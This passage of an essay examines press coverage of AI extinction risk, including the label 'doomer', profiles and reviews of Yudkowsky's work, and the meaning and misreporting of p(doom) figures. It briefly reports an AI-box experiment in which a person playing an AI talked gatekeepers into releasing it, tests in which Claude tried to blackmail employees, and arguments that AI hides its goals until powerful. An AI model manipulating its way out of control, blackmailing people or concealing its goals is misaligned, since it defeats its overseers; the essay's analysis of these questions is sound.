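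The post adds that outsiders use the word more often than the people it describes, frequently as a taunt. The word is also ambiguous. The author had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but a few people at a party defined it differently. The post suggests replacing it with "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it possible enough to worry about. The author preferred a full description, such as "people who assign 80+% to Doom", and thought the extra length might even be useful because it would discourage people from discussing each other instead of the evidence.

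Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the movement was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so its opponents were bound to call it something. This reader said "AI safety" no longer worked because people now used it for a different group with a different political programme. Yudkowsky had promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but hardly anybody adopted it. Another reader used "doomer" for a set of beliefs common around MIRI, of which pessimism was only one. "AI pessimist" has a further drawback because it would naturally include the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticise the AI industry and predictions of extinction equally harshly.

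Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, has adopted the label "doomer". The forum post acknowledges that adopting an insult can make it less hurtful, but says that a friendlier "doomer" would still be an identity.

No short alternative to "doomer" has caught on, as the label's defenders say and AISafety.info concedes, but this is mainly a problem for headline writers. In the article, a reporter can write that a scientist puts the risk at 10% and wants independent testing, which takes about a dozen words and tells readers much more. The argument about identity is harder to assess. One commenter thought that people become tribal because of how social media works, and that changing one word would make almost no difference. People worried about extinction have also been accused of using their own taunt, "AI risk deniers".

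### From playbook to White House memo

Weiss-Blatt's playbook defines "doomer," but the definition is hard to use. It describes someone who makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, gives no evidence for them, has consumed too much science fiction, says AI should be stopped, believes only a chosen few can stop it, and asks for money. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, added a seventh criterion, ignoring trade-offs. A person must meet all seven, and Weiss-Blatt thought this was true of both Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology.

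The list makes a lack of evidence part of the definition of a doomer, so calling someone a doomer assumes that their warnings are unfounded. It also doesn't fit the playbook's first example, Altman, whose company was building the technology and did not want to stop. Weiss-Blatt's underlying complaint about unchecked warnings is reasonable, but reporters could act on it by asking for evidence, without using the label.

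Two years later, in 2025, White House adviser Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong," a remark quoted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been a harmful distraction. Both men were at least making claims about the technology, which later events could support or refute.

By November 2025, Sacks was blaming the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." He described it as a billion-dollar plot by wealthy backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with charitable money. Fortune reported the claim in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), with a headline that mocked the idea but also repeated the phrase.

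Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported in 2026 that a new frontier model had led officials to reconsider their earlier scorn for AI safety. The headline was unusual in applying "doomer" to the government.

In September 2026 the hostility returned and intensified. Trump compared the fear of AI to the Russia investigation and accused Democrats of stoking it. Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season. The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser began to circulate in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser also brought up abortion,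 veganism and shrimp welfare, without tying any of them directly to Amodei.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei because they saw him as an easy target, given his politics and focus on safety. Amodei denies belonging to the effective altruism movement and has often praised the benefits of AI. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also criticized the movement, telling Axios that its beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

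No poll or experiment appears to have tested whether people judge a speaker differently when the speaker is called a "doomer" rather than described neutrally. Researchers could run such a test fairly cheaply by showing several groups of readers the same quote from the same scientist, calling the scientist a doomer in one version and an AI safety researcher in another, and asking how far the readers trust the quote. The results might well depend on politics, since some readers could think better of a scientist whom Trump's allies call a doomer.

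## Eliezer Yudkowsky in profiles, interviews and film

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a doomer by any definition, and he has become the model for a stock character into which writers can fit other people. The character is a self-taught genius with odd hobbies who prophesies the end of the world. Yudkowsky did teach himself and does predict extinction, so the portrait has some basis in fact. Critics of this coverage complain that readers learn about the man but little about his argument or about anyone else who works on AI safety.

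### The TIME essay and the White House

On March 29, 2023, TIME published an essay by Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). More than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, had just signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky had not signed, because he thought the letter understated the problem.

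Yudkowsky argued that engineers could not learn the way they usually do, by trial and error, with an AI much smarter than people, because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to correct it. Researchers would have to succeed on the "first really critical try", and he thought they were nowhere near ready. He wrote that the whole field would shut down the next day if AI developers had to meet even the standards for a road bridge. In his view, nobody had a plan, and AI was becoming more capable much faster than researchers were making progress on alignment, the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

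He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. To enforce it, he wrote, governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange". He added that sensible people new to the idea deserved to hear honestly what stopping would take. He also wrote that if such a ban came about, he and his partner would hold each other, because a child called Nina might live.

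Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, under anything like current conditions, "is that literally everyone on Earth will die", and this was the sentence that spread. The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at a White House briefing, according to the transcript at The American Presidency Project. Doocy first asked whether the White House would regulate AI, as the signatories of the open letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, gave a prepared answer about a blueprint the administration had released the previous October.

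Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, expected everyone on Earth to die unless there was an indefinite pause, and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked. After another question, about whether Biden feared that AI would become self-aware, Jean-Pierre said, "Thank you for the drama," and moved on.

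Doocy didn't name Yudkowsky, and he changed the claim. The essay was about superhumanly smart AI, while Doocy spoke of "AI development", a broader term that also covers systems like spam filters. He also left out "most likely", though this matters less because Yudkowsky's next line called extinction the obvious outcome. The question about self-awareness had little to do with the essay, whose argument doesn't depend on it. Nobody at the briefing mentioned the bridge, the single critical try or the airstrikes.

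Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* printed Yudkowsky's sentence in full. Other outlets focused on the laughter. The Independent headlined its report *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023), and Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* treated the exchange as comedy about a "robot apocalypse". Business Insider quoted a different phrase from the essay, "shut it all down". One reader commenting on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and television hosts dismiss an approaching comet. Another was alarmed that a prominent member of the community had called for military strikes.

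The coverage was thin, but within a day Yudkowsky had got the possibility of extinction into a White House briefing, which he probably would not have done with a more careful sentence.

### Profiles and reviews

A year later, Andrew Marantz's New Yorker report "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" opened in Katja Grace's well-stocked apartment and applied some of the character's traits to a whole social circle. Paul Crowley, whom the article mentions, responded that it focused on the people rather than their ideas. That is a fair description, though a report about a social scene is bound to describe the people in it.

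In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a system that behaves well in training may pursue quite different goals once it is powerful, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference from people. Lawfare's review, which set out the book's argument with some care, noted that the New York Times had called Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom".

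Three longer articles about the book differ widely. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), in the New Statesman, is the most hostile. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* (Konstantinou) is a review essay in the magazine ARC. Albergotti (2025) interviewed both authors for the news site Semafor in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. None of the articles describes Yudkowsky's clothes or home.

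| | Watkins | Konstantinou | Albergotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | His influence through blogs and fan fiction | A child who wanted to save the world | The book's title, and Yudkowsky on sounding alarmist |
| Biography | Leaving school, Harry Potter fan fiction, his brother's death | Skipping school and college, fan fiction, a party at Peter Thiel's house | None |
| Religious vocabulary | "Guru", "disciple", "cult", "AI God" | "Techno-cult", "creed", "eschatological faith" | Only "doomsday", in the headline |
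| Space for the argument | One paragraph of 17 | Much of the essay, with objections | Most of the article |
| Other people quoted or cited on AI risk | No AI safety researcher | Soares, three critics, the heads of AI companies | Soares, an anonymous essayist, a survey |

Watkins gives the fullest version of the character, calling Yudkowsky "not a serious person" and reading the book as the work of someone terrified of death. Watkins quotes the moving eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his brother Yehuda, who died at 19, then compares Yudkowsky at length with Simone Weil, the French philosopher and mystic. Watkins credits Soares only with restraining his co-author's wordiness, and near the end admits of the book's subject, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all."

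Watkins also says that the authors left out "nuclear strikes on data centres" this time to make Yudkowsky look sane. Yudkowsky's essay had proposed airstrikes and accepted some risk of nuclear war as a consequence, but it had not proposed using nuclear weapons. According to Konstantinou, the authors would still accept war with a nuclear state if the ban required it.

Konstantinou uses much of the same biography, including a remark from 1998 in which the young Yudkowsky sided with the machines: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." But Konstantinou also tests the book's reasoning, objecting that it moves too quickly from an AI that seeks some power to one that seeks as much as possible. A person who wants to cross the street doesn't set out to conquer the city, even if owning the city would make crossing slightly easier.

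Konstantinou's essay is long enough to cover both the fan fiction and the argument, and he also raises a practical objection. Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to control AI chips much as they control enriched uranium. Konstantinou points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it may be possible to make AI far more efficient, and a dangerous system might one day run in a data centre too small for inspectors to notice. Anyone who is nearly certain of extinction could then justify almost unlimited surveillance. Konstantinou is unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right but thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss them.

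Albergotti explains the book's argument without telling Yudkowsky's life story, and he remains unconvinced, partly because the argument can't be disproved. But the book gave him a reason to tell readers about the "black box problem", the fact that nobody fully understands how large models work. Oddly, the article's section for disagreement quotes an anonymous, self-described computational physicist from the blogging site Medium, even though many named researchers disagree with Yudkowsky.

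The same article cites a survey in which AI experts gave a median estimate of a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction. The first version said 5% of researchers believed AI would lead to extinction, which Semafor later corrected. The mistake made a moderate worry shared by much of the field look like the firm belief of a small minority.

### The man in the first paragraph

Many shorter reviews begin with Yudkowsky himself or with religion. The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, introduces him as "Big Yud to his enemies" and places him among Silicon Valley's "tech-adjacent druids". The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* compares the AI world to "an arcane religion" with priests and worshippers. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic, describes him as "prophesying" and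 calls Soares a "fellow apocalypticist". Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, wanted the book to be a wake-up call, but its *Book Review* still opens by comparing Yudkowsky to "a figure from Greek tragedy".

Some of this biography is relevant. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence and then decided that it would kill everyone, so his change of mind is part of his case as well as a good story. A review in The Spectator opens with an experiment he ran in 2002. A person playing an AI had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it from an imaginary box, and at least two gatekeepers gave in. The anecdote makes him sound eccentric, but it also bears on whether people could keep a clever machine locked up. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that his Harry Potter story inspired both Caroline Ellison, an executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's collapsed cryptocurrency business,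 and the leader of a group linked to several killings. These details are less relevant, because what his readers did is not evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

Other reviewers left out the portrait of Yudkowsky. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that the only question that matters about such a book is whether it is correct. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts the book's point that developers can't make a model follow instructions predictably, but argues that its early chapters show why the path to extinction is probably not so simple.

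Soares is the main voice in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, which reduces Yudkowsky to "another MIRI colleague". The report still has "doomers" in the headline and unnamed critics rejecting an "extreme vision", so the "AI doomer" character evidently doesn't depend on Yudkowsky.

By September 2026, the "AI doomer" character was familiar enough for a small satirical website to parody. In *AI Doomsday Scold Dismayed That People Keep Making Plans* (Eckleburg, 2026), Yudkowsky warns that AI may kill everyone, but people keep making dinner reservations. The illustration shows him looking glumly at a laptop, with a dog in a party hat behind him.

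### *The AI Doc*

Yudkowsky is one of many speakers in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in cinemas on March 27, 2026. Roher, whose wife was pregnant during the filming, asks people whether they would have a child now. Yudkowsky says he won't. Sam Altman answers that he is not scared and is "expecting in March". Silverstein (2026) reports in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Altman's line drew a half-laugh and half-gasp at the premiere.

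The film groups its speakers by outlook. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of extinction seriously, describes the order in *Movie Review*. People who fear extinction come first, among them Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy, Jeffrey Ladish and Ajeya Cotra. Roher panics and looks for optimists, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. A third group, which includes Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, talks about deepfakes, inequality and other present harms. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind follow. Musk agreed to take part but never did, and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

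These groups don't correspond neatly to views about risk. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, appears with the optimists, while her brother Dario, who runs the same company, appears with the chief executives. She talks almost entirely about benefits, though Mowshowitz points out that she doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction.

Reviewers simplified the groups further. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) put "pessimists or doomers" on one side and "optimists or accelerationists" on the other. Book and Film Globe's *'The A.I. Doc' Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* listed "Scouts, Accelerationists, and Doomers" and attributed the names to the media. Most viewers probably left without a clear idea of the individuals. DiCristino (2026), in *THE AI DOC*, admitted to not knowing who most of them were, apart from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Film Festival Today's *SXSW Review*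 (2026) described it as hard to keep track of who was saying what. Yudkowsky hardly dominates the film, but viewers who forget the names may still remember groups such as the doomers.

Several reviewers accused the film of misplaced balance but disagreed about who benefited. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) says the film "sane-washes the loudest doomers" and gives too much authority to people invested in panic. Watkins had used similar wording about the book five months earlier. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) is more critical of the film for letting company executives speak unchallenged despite a "gigantic conflict of interest". In *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, Brian Tallerico wanted Roher to ask the enthusiasts which people would be able to afford the private tutors and doctors they promised.

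Mowshowitz thought the enthusiasts offered essentially one argument, that technology had been good before and so would be good again. He didn't want Roher to cut them, since their lack of arguments was informative, but he believed there were better reasons to doubt extinction that nobody in the film gave. Verdon and Rob Bensinger of MIRI both praised the film, which suggests each side felt fairly treated and is some defence against the charge of bias. That defence doesn't cover the film's treatment of present-harms critics such as Gebru. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* complained that she appears only briefly.

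### Room for other researchers

Yudkowsky and his colleagues sought much of this attention. Aaronson wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares had asked supporters to order their book early so that it might reach the bestseller lists and become "part of The Discourse". A comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* described the book and its publicity as something the institute had never tried before. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that the book might put some people off, but that somebody had to say "what's actually happening".

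Long interviews also give him time to explain himself, although it is mostly his quotable lines that spread. After more than three hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he told young listeners, "Don't expect it to be a long life", a line Konstantinou quotes. He told Ezra Klein that humanity was like ants on a site where a skyscraper is being built, and Newport retold the comparison in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. Ladish makes a similar comparison in the documentary, with a highway instead of a skyscraper.

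Critics have their own reason to focus on Yudkowsky. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose opponents say their work will destroy the world, wanted to answer the AI safety community but found no standard argument to address. They chose Yudkowsky as its "central figure" and his book as the closest thing to a canonical case. The choice is practical, but refuting him does not refute the more moderate arguments. Clara Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, calls him the founder of the field but describes his institute, MIRI, as increasingly isolated from it.

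Technical work barely appears in the three long articles. Konstantinou mentions contrived tests in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail employees, but doesn't mention anyone who ran them. The documentary has interviews with people from the field, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom Techdirt lists among the film's doomers. But in Mowshowitz's account, the worried speakers explain why AI is dangerous without describing experiments, and he couldn't remember anyone saying "alignment".

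Yudkowsky didn't necessarily take anybody's place. An editor who turned down a review of his book would probably have run a review of another book, not an interview about a monitoring program that misses subtle cheating. The stronger complaint is about the articles that editors did run, where a single call to a less certain researcher would have shown readers that someone can worry about extinction without expecting it. Albergotti came closest to including such people, but his article mentions them only as a survey result.

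## The p(doom) question

A reporter can ask a researcher "What's your p(doom)?" to find out whether the researcher expects extinction or merely worries about it. The answer is a percentage, which is quick to give and fits into a headline, so the question has become routine in interviews about AI. The answer is also easy to misreport, because people who give the same percentage may be thinking of different events and time periods.

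### From a forum comment to the interview stage

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is from May 2009, when Tim Tyler, a programmer, asked on LessWrong why it had been "so consistently overestimated" and suggested that some people who predicted disaster were seeking attention. He was writing about more than AI, and his examples were Al Gore, the scientists behind the Doomsday Clock, and the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book on the dangers of the century mentioned a probability of 0.5. A year later Tyler advised against getting a p(doom) from an organisation that wanted donations to save the world. A reader who later searched for other early uses found none before 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in one of a series of conversations involving MIRI.

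The term reached the general press in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, published in Fortune on July 7, Eisikovits (2023) wrote that executives and safety researchers had been making "P(doom)" predictions for a few months. A week later Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, described the question as a dark in-joke that had become serious.

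Kevin Roose wrote about p(doom) in the New York Times on December 6, and two more explainers appeared the next day. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023) presented a scale from zero to 100, with Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) also described a score out of 100, where a high score means "you're a doomer".

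The Business Insider writer, whose article was a joke, then volunteered a personal p(doom) of "maybe 0.05". Out of 100, that is one chance in 2,000. On the scale from 0 to 1 used in The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, it would be one chance in 20, which is 100 times higher.

By September 2025 the question was familiar enough that Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, put it to Amodei on a conference stage. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei said "I really hate that term" and then gave a figure of 25%. Public tables now list figures for about forty people, including a live streamer, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission and two journalists who cover AI, Roose (5–15%) and Casey Newton (5%).

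### Why the number suits reporters

A reporter needs no technical background to ask for a percentage, readers feel that they understand the answer, and any two answers are easy to compare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column on what would follow if the people worried about AI were right, compared Elon Musk's 20% with Amodei's 10–25% and podcaster Lex Fridman's 10%. It also quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose answer is much harder to rank because he avoided giving a number. He called himself optimistic but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

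Even a high p(doom) estimate can sound optimistic next to a higher one. Windows Central reported that Roman Yampolskiy put the chance of AI ending humanity at 99.9%, and described Musk, whose estimate was 20%, as "seemingly optimistic".

The event being described can also change while the number stays the same. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave Amodei's 10–25% as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". On stage in 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they would go "really, really well". Axios told readers the question was about the destruction of humanity, while Windows Central used the same 25% under a headline about job losses. "Really, really badly" could cover either, as well as a permanent dictatorship. His two figures also add up to 100%, which excludes a future that is partly good and partly bad, so he was probably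 not attempting a careful forecast.

Numbers also lose their dates and caveats. One public table presents an answer from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as a probability range of 5–50% and dates it 2025, though he gave the answer in 2011. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, quotes him more fully. Legg was talking about the first year after AI reaches roughly human level, and he began with "I don't know" and ended with "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this".

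### The multiplication behind a p(doom)

Someone's total p(doom) depends on two separate judgements. If only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe by a given date) = P(advanced AI by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given advanced AI)

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, agree that if companies build AI that outperforms people at almost everything by 2050, there is a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe by then. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that companies will build it in time, so her overall estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Ben thinks there is only a 25% chance, so his overall estimate is 5%. They disagree only about how soon such AI will arrive, but a reporter who compared their overall estimates would probably describe Ana as much more worried about advanced AI.

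Two people can also give the same number and disagree about the danger. Carla is sure that companies will build such an AI and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dev thinks there is a 20% chance that they will build it and a 50% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if they do. Both would answer "10%", although Dev thinks the technology is five times as dangerous as Carla does.

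It is often unclear whether a published figure includes the first factor. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI safety institute, put the risk at 50% if somebody builds superintelligence. Tables list this next to other people's totals. To compare Irving's figure with Ana's, a reader would first have to multiply his 50% by the chance that somebody builds it.

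The danger also depends on what people do about it. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares object to a single p(doom) and would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. On the If Anyone Builds It page, they distinguish people whose number is high because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. They write that if most experts hold the second view but readers assume they hold the first, high numbers could discourage people from preventing a preventable disaster.

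### Paul Christiano's two numbers

On May 3, 2023, several outlets reported on Paul Christiano's interview with the podcast *Bankless*. Christiano had led work on language model alignment at OpenAI and was then running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In The Independent, *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* (Cuthbertson, 2023) reported that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity". In Fortune, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) had a much lower number in its headline. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance* (2023) had the higher number in the headline and the lower one in the summary underneath.

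None of the outlets made up a number. Bove's article shows that Christiano had put the chance of doom soon after AI reached human level at perhaps "50-50". He had also given a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. Cuthbertson left out the second estimate, so readers had little reason to think that "doom" included outcomes that most people survive.

Christiano had already published a fuller list on April 27, mainly because people were misinterpreting numbers he had given on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

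| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that don't share human values come to govern the world | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% includes all the other events in the table, plus another 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia. It seems to be what Christiano meant by "50-50". The 10 to 20% best matches the 11% for a deadly takeover. Most people survive in more than half of the futures that make up the 46%, so "the destruction of humanity" describes that figure poorly.

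Christiano is partly to blame, since he used "doom" on air for outcomes that few listeners would have called doom. But he was unusually frank about how rough his numbers were, writing that they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. In a later comment, he said that his 15% estimate for a takeover by human-built AI systems would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent one.

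The Independent's headline also called Christiano the "ChatGPT creator". He had helped invent the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, but he left the company in 2021, the year before it came out. In December 2023 Business Insider quoted only his 10 to 20% estimate, seven months after its own headline had said 50%. At least one public table still lists him at 50%.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

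Geoffrey Hinton has also given two numbers, but both are for the same risk. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024, he said he thought the existential risk was above 50%. He added that he didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and that 10 to 20% was a plausible figure if he took into account the views of everyone he knew.

Both figures are reasonable to report. The higher one, "more than 50 percent", is Hinton's own reading of the evidence, and the lower one, 10 to 20%, allows for the chance that he is wrong and his colleagues are right. If Anyone Builds It quotes only the higher figure, which it correctly describes as a personal estimate. The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) used the lower one and attached it to human extinction within thirty years. Hinton had given the same range six months earlier,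 so the odds must have been "shortened" from some older figure. TechSpot gave the same 10 to 20% as the chance that AI systems "will take over", an outcome people might survive.

Hinton's lower figure already reflects his colleagues' opinions, so an average of experts' answers that includes both him and them counts those opinions twice. If many experts adjust their answers in this way, they may appear to agree more than they do. Hinton has since told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported.

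Yoshua Bengio gave ABC a p(doom) of about 20% in July 2023. He put the chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or people would then turn it against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. Multiplied together, these give at least 25%, so something else must have lowered his estimate. Perhaps he thought that some large attacks would fail. If the first two factors were exactly 50%, a third factor of 80% would produce his answer.

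Because Bengio's estimate comes with its inputs, readers can dispute each one, which they can't do with a bare number. Someone who now thinks human-level AI by 2033 is 90% likely, but accepts the other inputs, would get 36%. Someone who doubts that anybody could turn AI against humanity on that scale can lower the second input. A journalist can print the inputs in about two sentences.

### Extreme answers and surveys

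The people with the most extreme estimates are memorable, but their exact numbers are hard to establish. Axios gives Yampolskiy's as 99.99%, and elsewhere it ranges from 99.9% to 99.999999%. The lowest figure leaves humanity one chance in 1,000 and the highest one in 100 million, a difference nobody could support with evidence. Lists put Yann LeCun below 0.01%, which is apparently someone's numerical version of his comment that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out.

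Hinton once said Yudkowsky's p(doom) was 99.999%. The website for Yudkowsky's book has a note correcting this, which says that 99.999% would be "an insane degree of confidence".

Researchers give much less dramatic answers in surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, within a hundred years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. IT Brew (2024) called the 5% an "average estimate", which many readers would take to be the mean.

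The mean and the median differ because a few very high answers raise the mean. Very low answers can't offset them, since a probability can't be less than zero. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70%. The middle two answers are both 5, so the median is 5%, while the mean is 14.3%. If the last researcher had said 99%, the mean would have been 17.2% and the median would still have been 5%.

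Both figures are valid. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that "means are misleading" even within one person's estimate, if their uncertainty about the inputs covers several orders of magnitude. A small chance of a very high risk can then account for most of the mean.

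The same survey can sound quite different depending on which statistic is quoted. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an earlier survey, from 2022, in which 48% of 738 respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A skeptic could say just as accurately that most respondents put the chance below 10%. Results also depend on who is surveyed. Fast Company cited a survey of AI engineers whose average p(doom) was 40%, nearly three times the mean among the published researchers.

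The lowest expert estimates come from a forecasting tournament in late 2022. AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade one another. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants who persuaded others.

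All these surveys record opinions from 2022 and 2023. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes large advances in AI capabilities since then, including in cyberattacks and AI research. Some individuals have changed their answers. Scott Aaronson, whom Astral Codex Ten listed at 2% in 2023, gave 5–50% in October 2026, depending on the definition of "doom". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that his number had risen from about 20% to more than 80% in two years.

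### The case against asking

Some of the strongest criticism of the question comes from people who take the risk seriously. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the term can refer to the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after somebody builds superintelligence. A person could give a very different answer to each version without contradicting themselves. Axios set Fridman's 10% beside Musk's 20%, but Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

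People also mean different things by "doom". *Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes the deaths of billions of people from human extinction, and both from the loss of much of the future's potential value. A reader of King's essay imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think that people will very probably lose power to AI without dying out. Alice counts this as doom and answers 90%. Bob is thinking only of extinction, so he answers 5% and says that building AI is worth the risk. They disagree about whether building AI is worth losing power to it, but their answers make it look as if they disagree about what will happen.

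Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, object that nobody has a sound method for estimating p(doom). Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares it with other estimates of risk. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to support a prediction. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid, even though nobody has ever seen one hit the Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size with frequency. No comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

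A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't tell us much about the accuracy of their p(doom) either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1%, and so overestimates every risk smaller than that. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. So even an excellent forecaster of elections and wars might overestimate the risk of extinction many times over without anybody noticing.

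This is a strong argument against basing a law on somebody's 10% estimate, which is the use Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. The argument applies less clearly to reporters who ask for estimates. In the 2022 tournament, a fairly high estimate among the AI specialists was at least a hundred times a fairly low one among the superforecasters. Readers learn something from knowing that experts are this uncertain, but they can't learn it from an article that quotes only one person's number.

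Critics also think that people use p(doom) to show which group they belong to. King calls the number a "shibboleth", and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that some people in AI safety claim a high p(doom) to show commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards" and lose sight of how alarming even a 5% chance should be.

A 2026 LessWrong essay adds that it is odd to ask for a probability from someone who can affect the outcome, rather than from an observer. Someone who tells a spouse that there is an 8% chance of divorce, for example, may make divorce more likely. The objection applies well to Amodei's interview, because he runs one of the companies whose decisions will affect the risk. The audience might have learned more from hearing what he would do if the risk rose to 40% than from his estimate of 25%.

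### The case for asking

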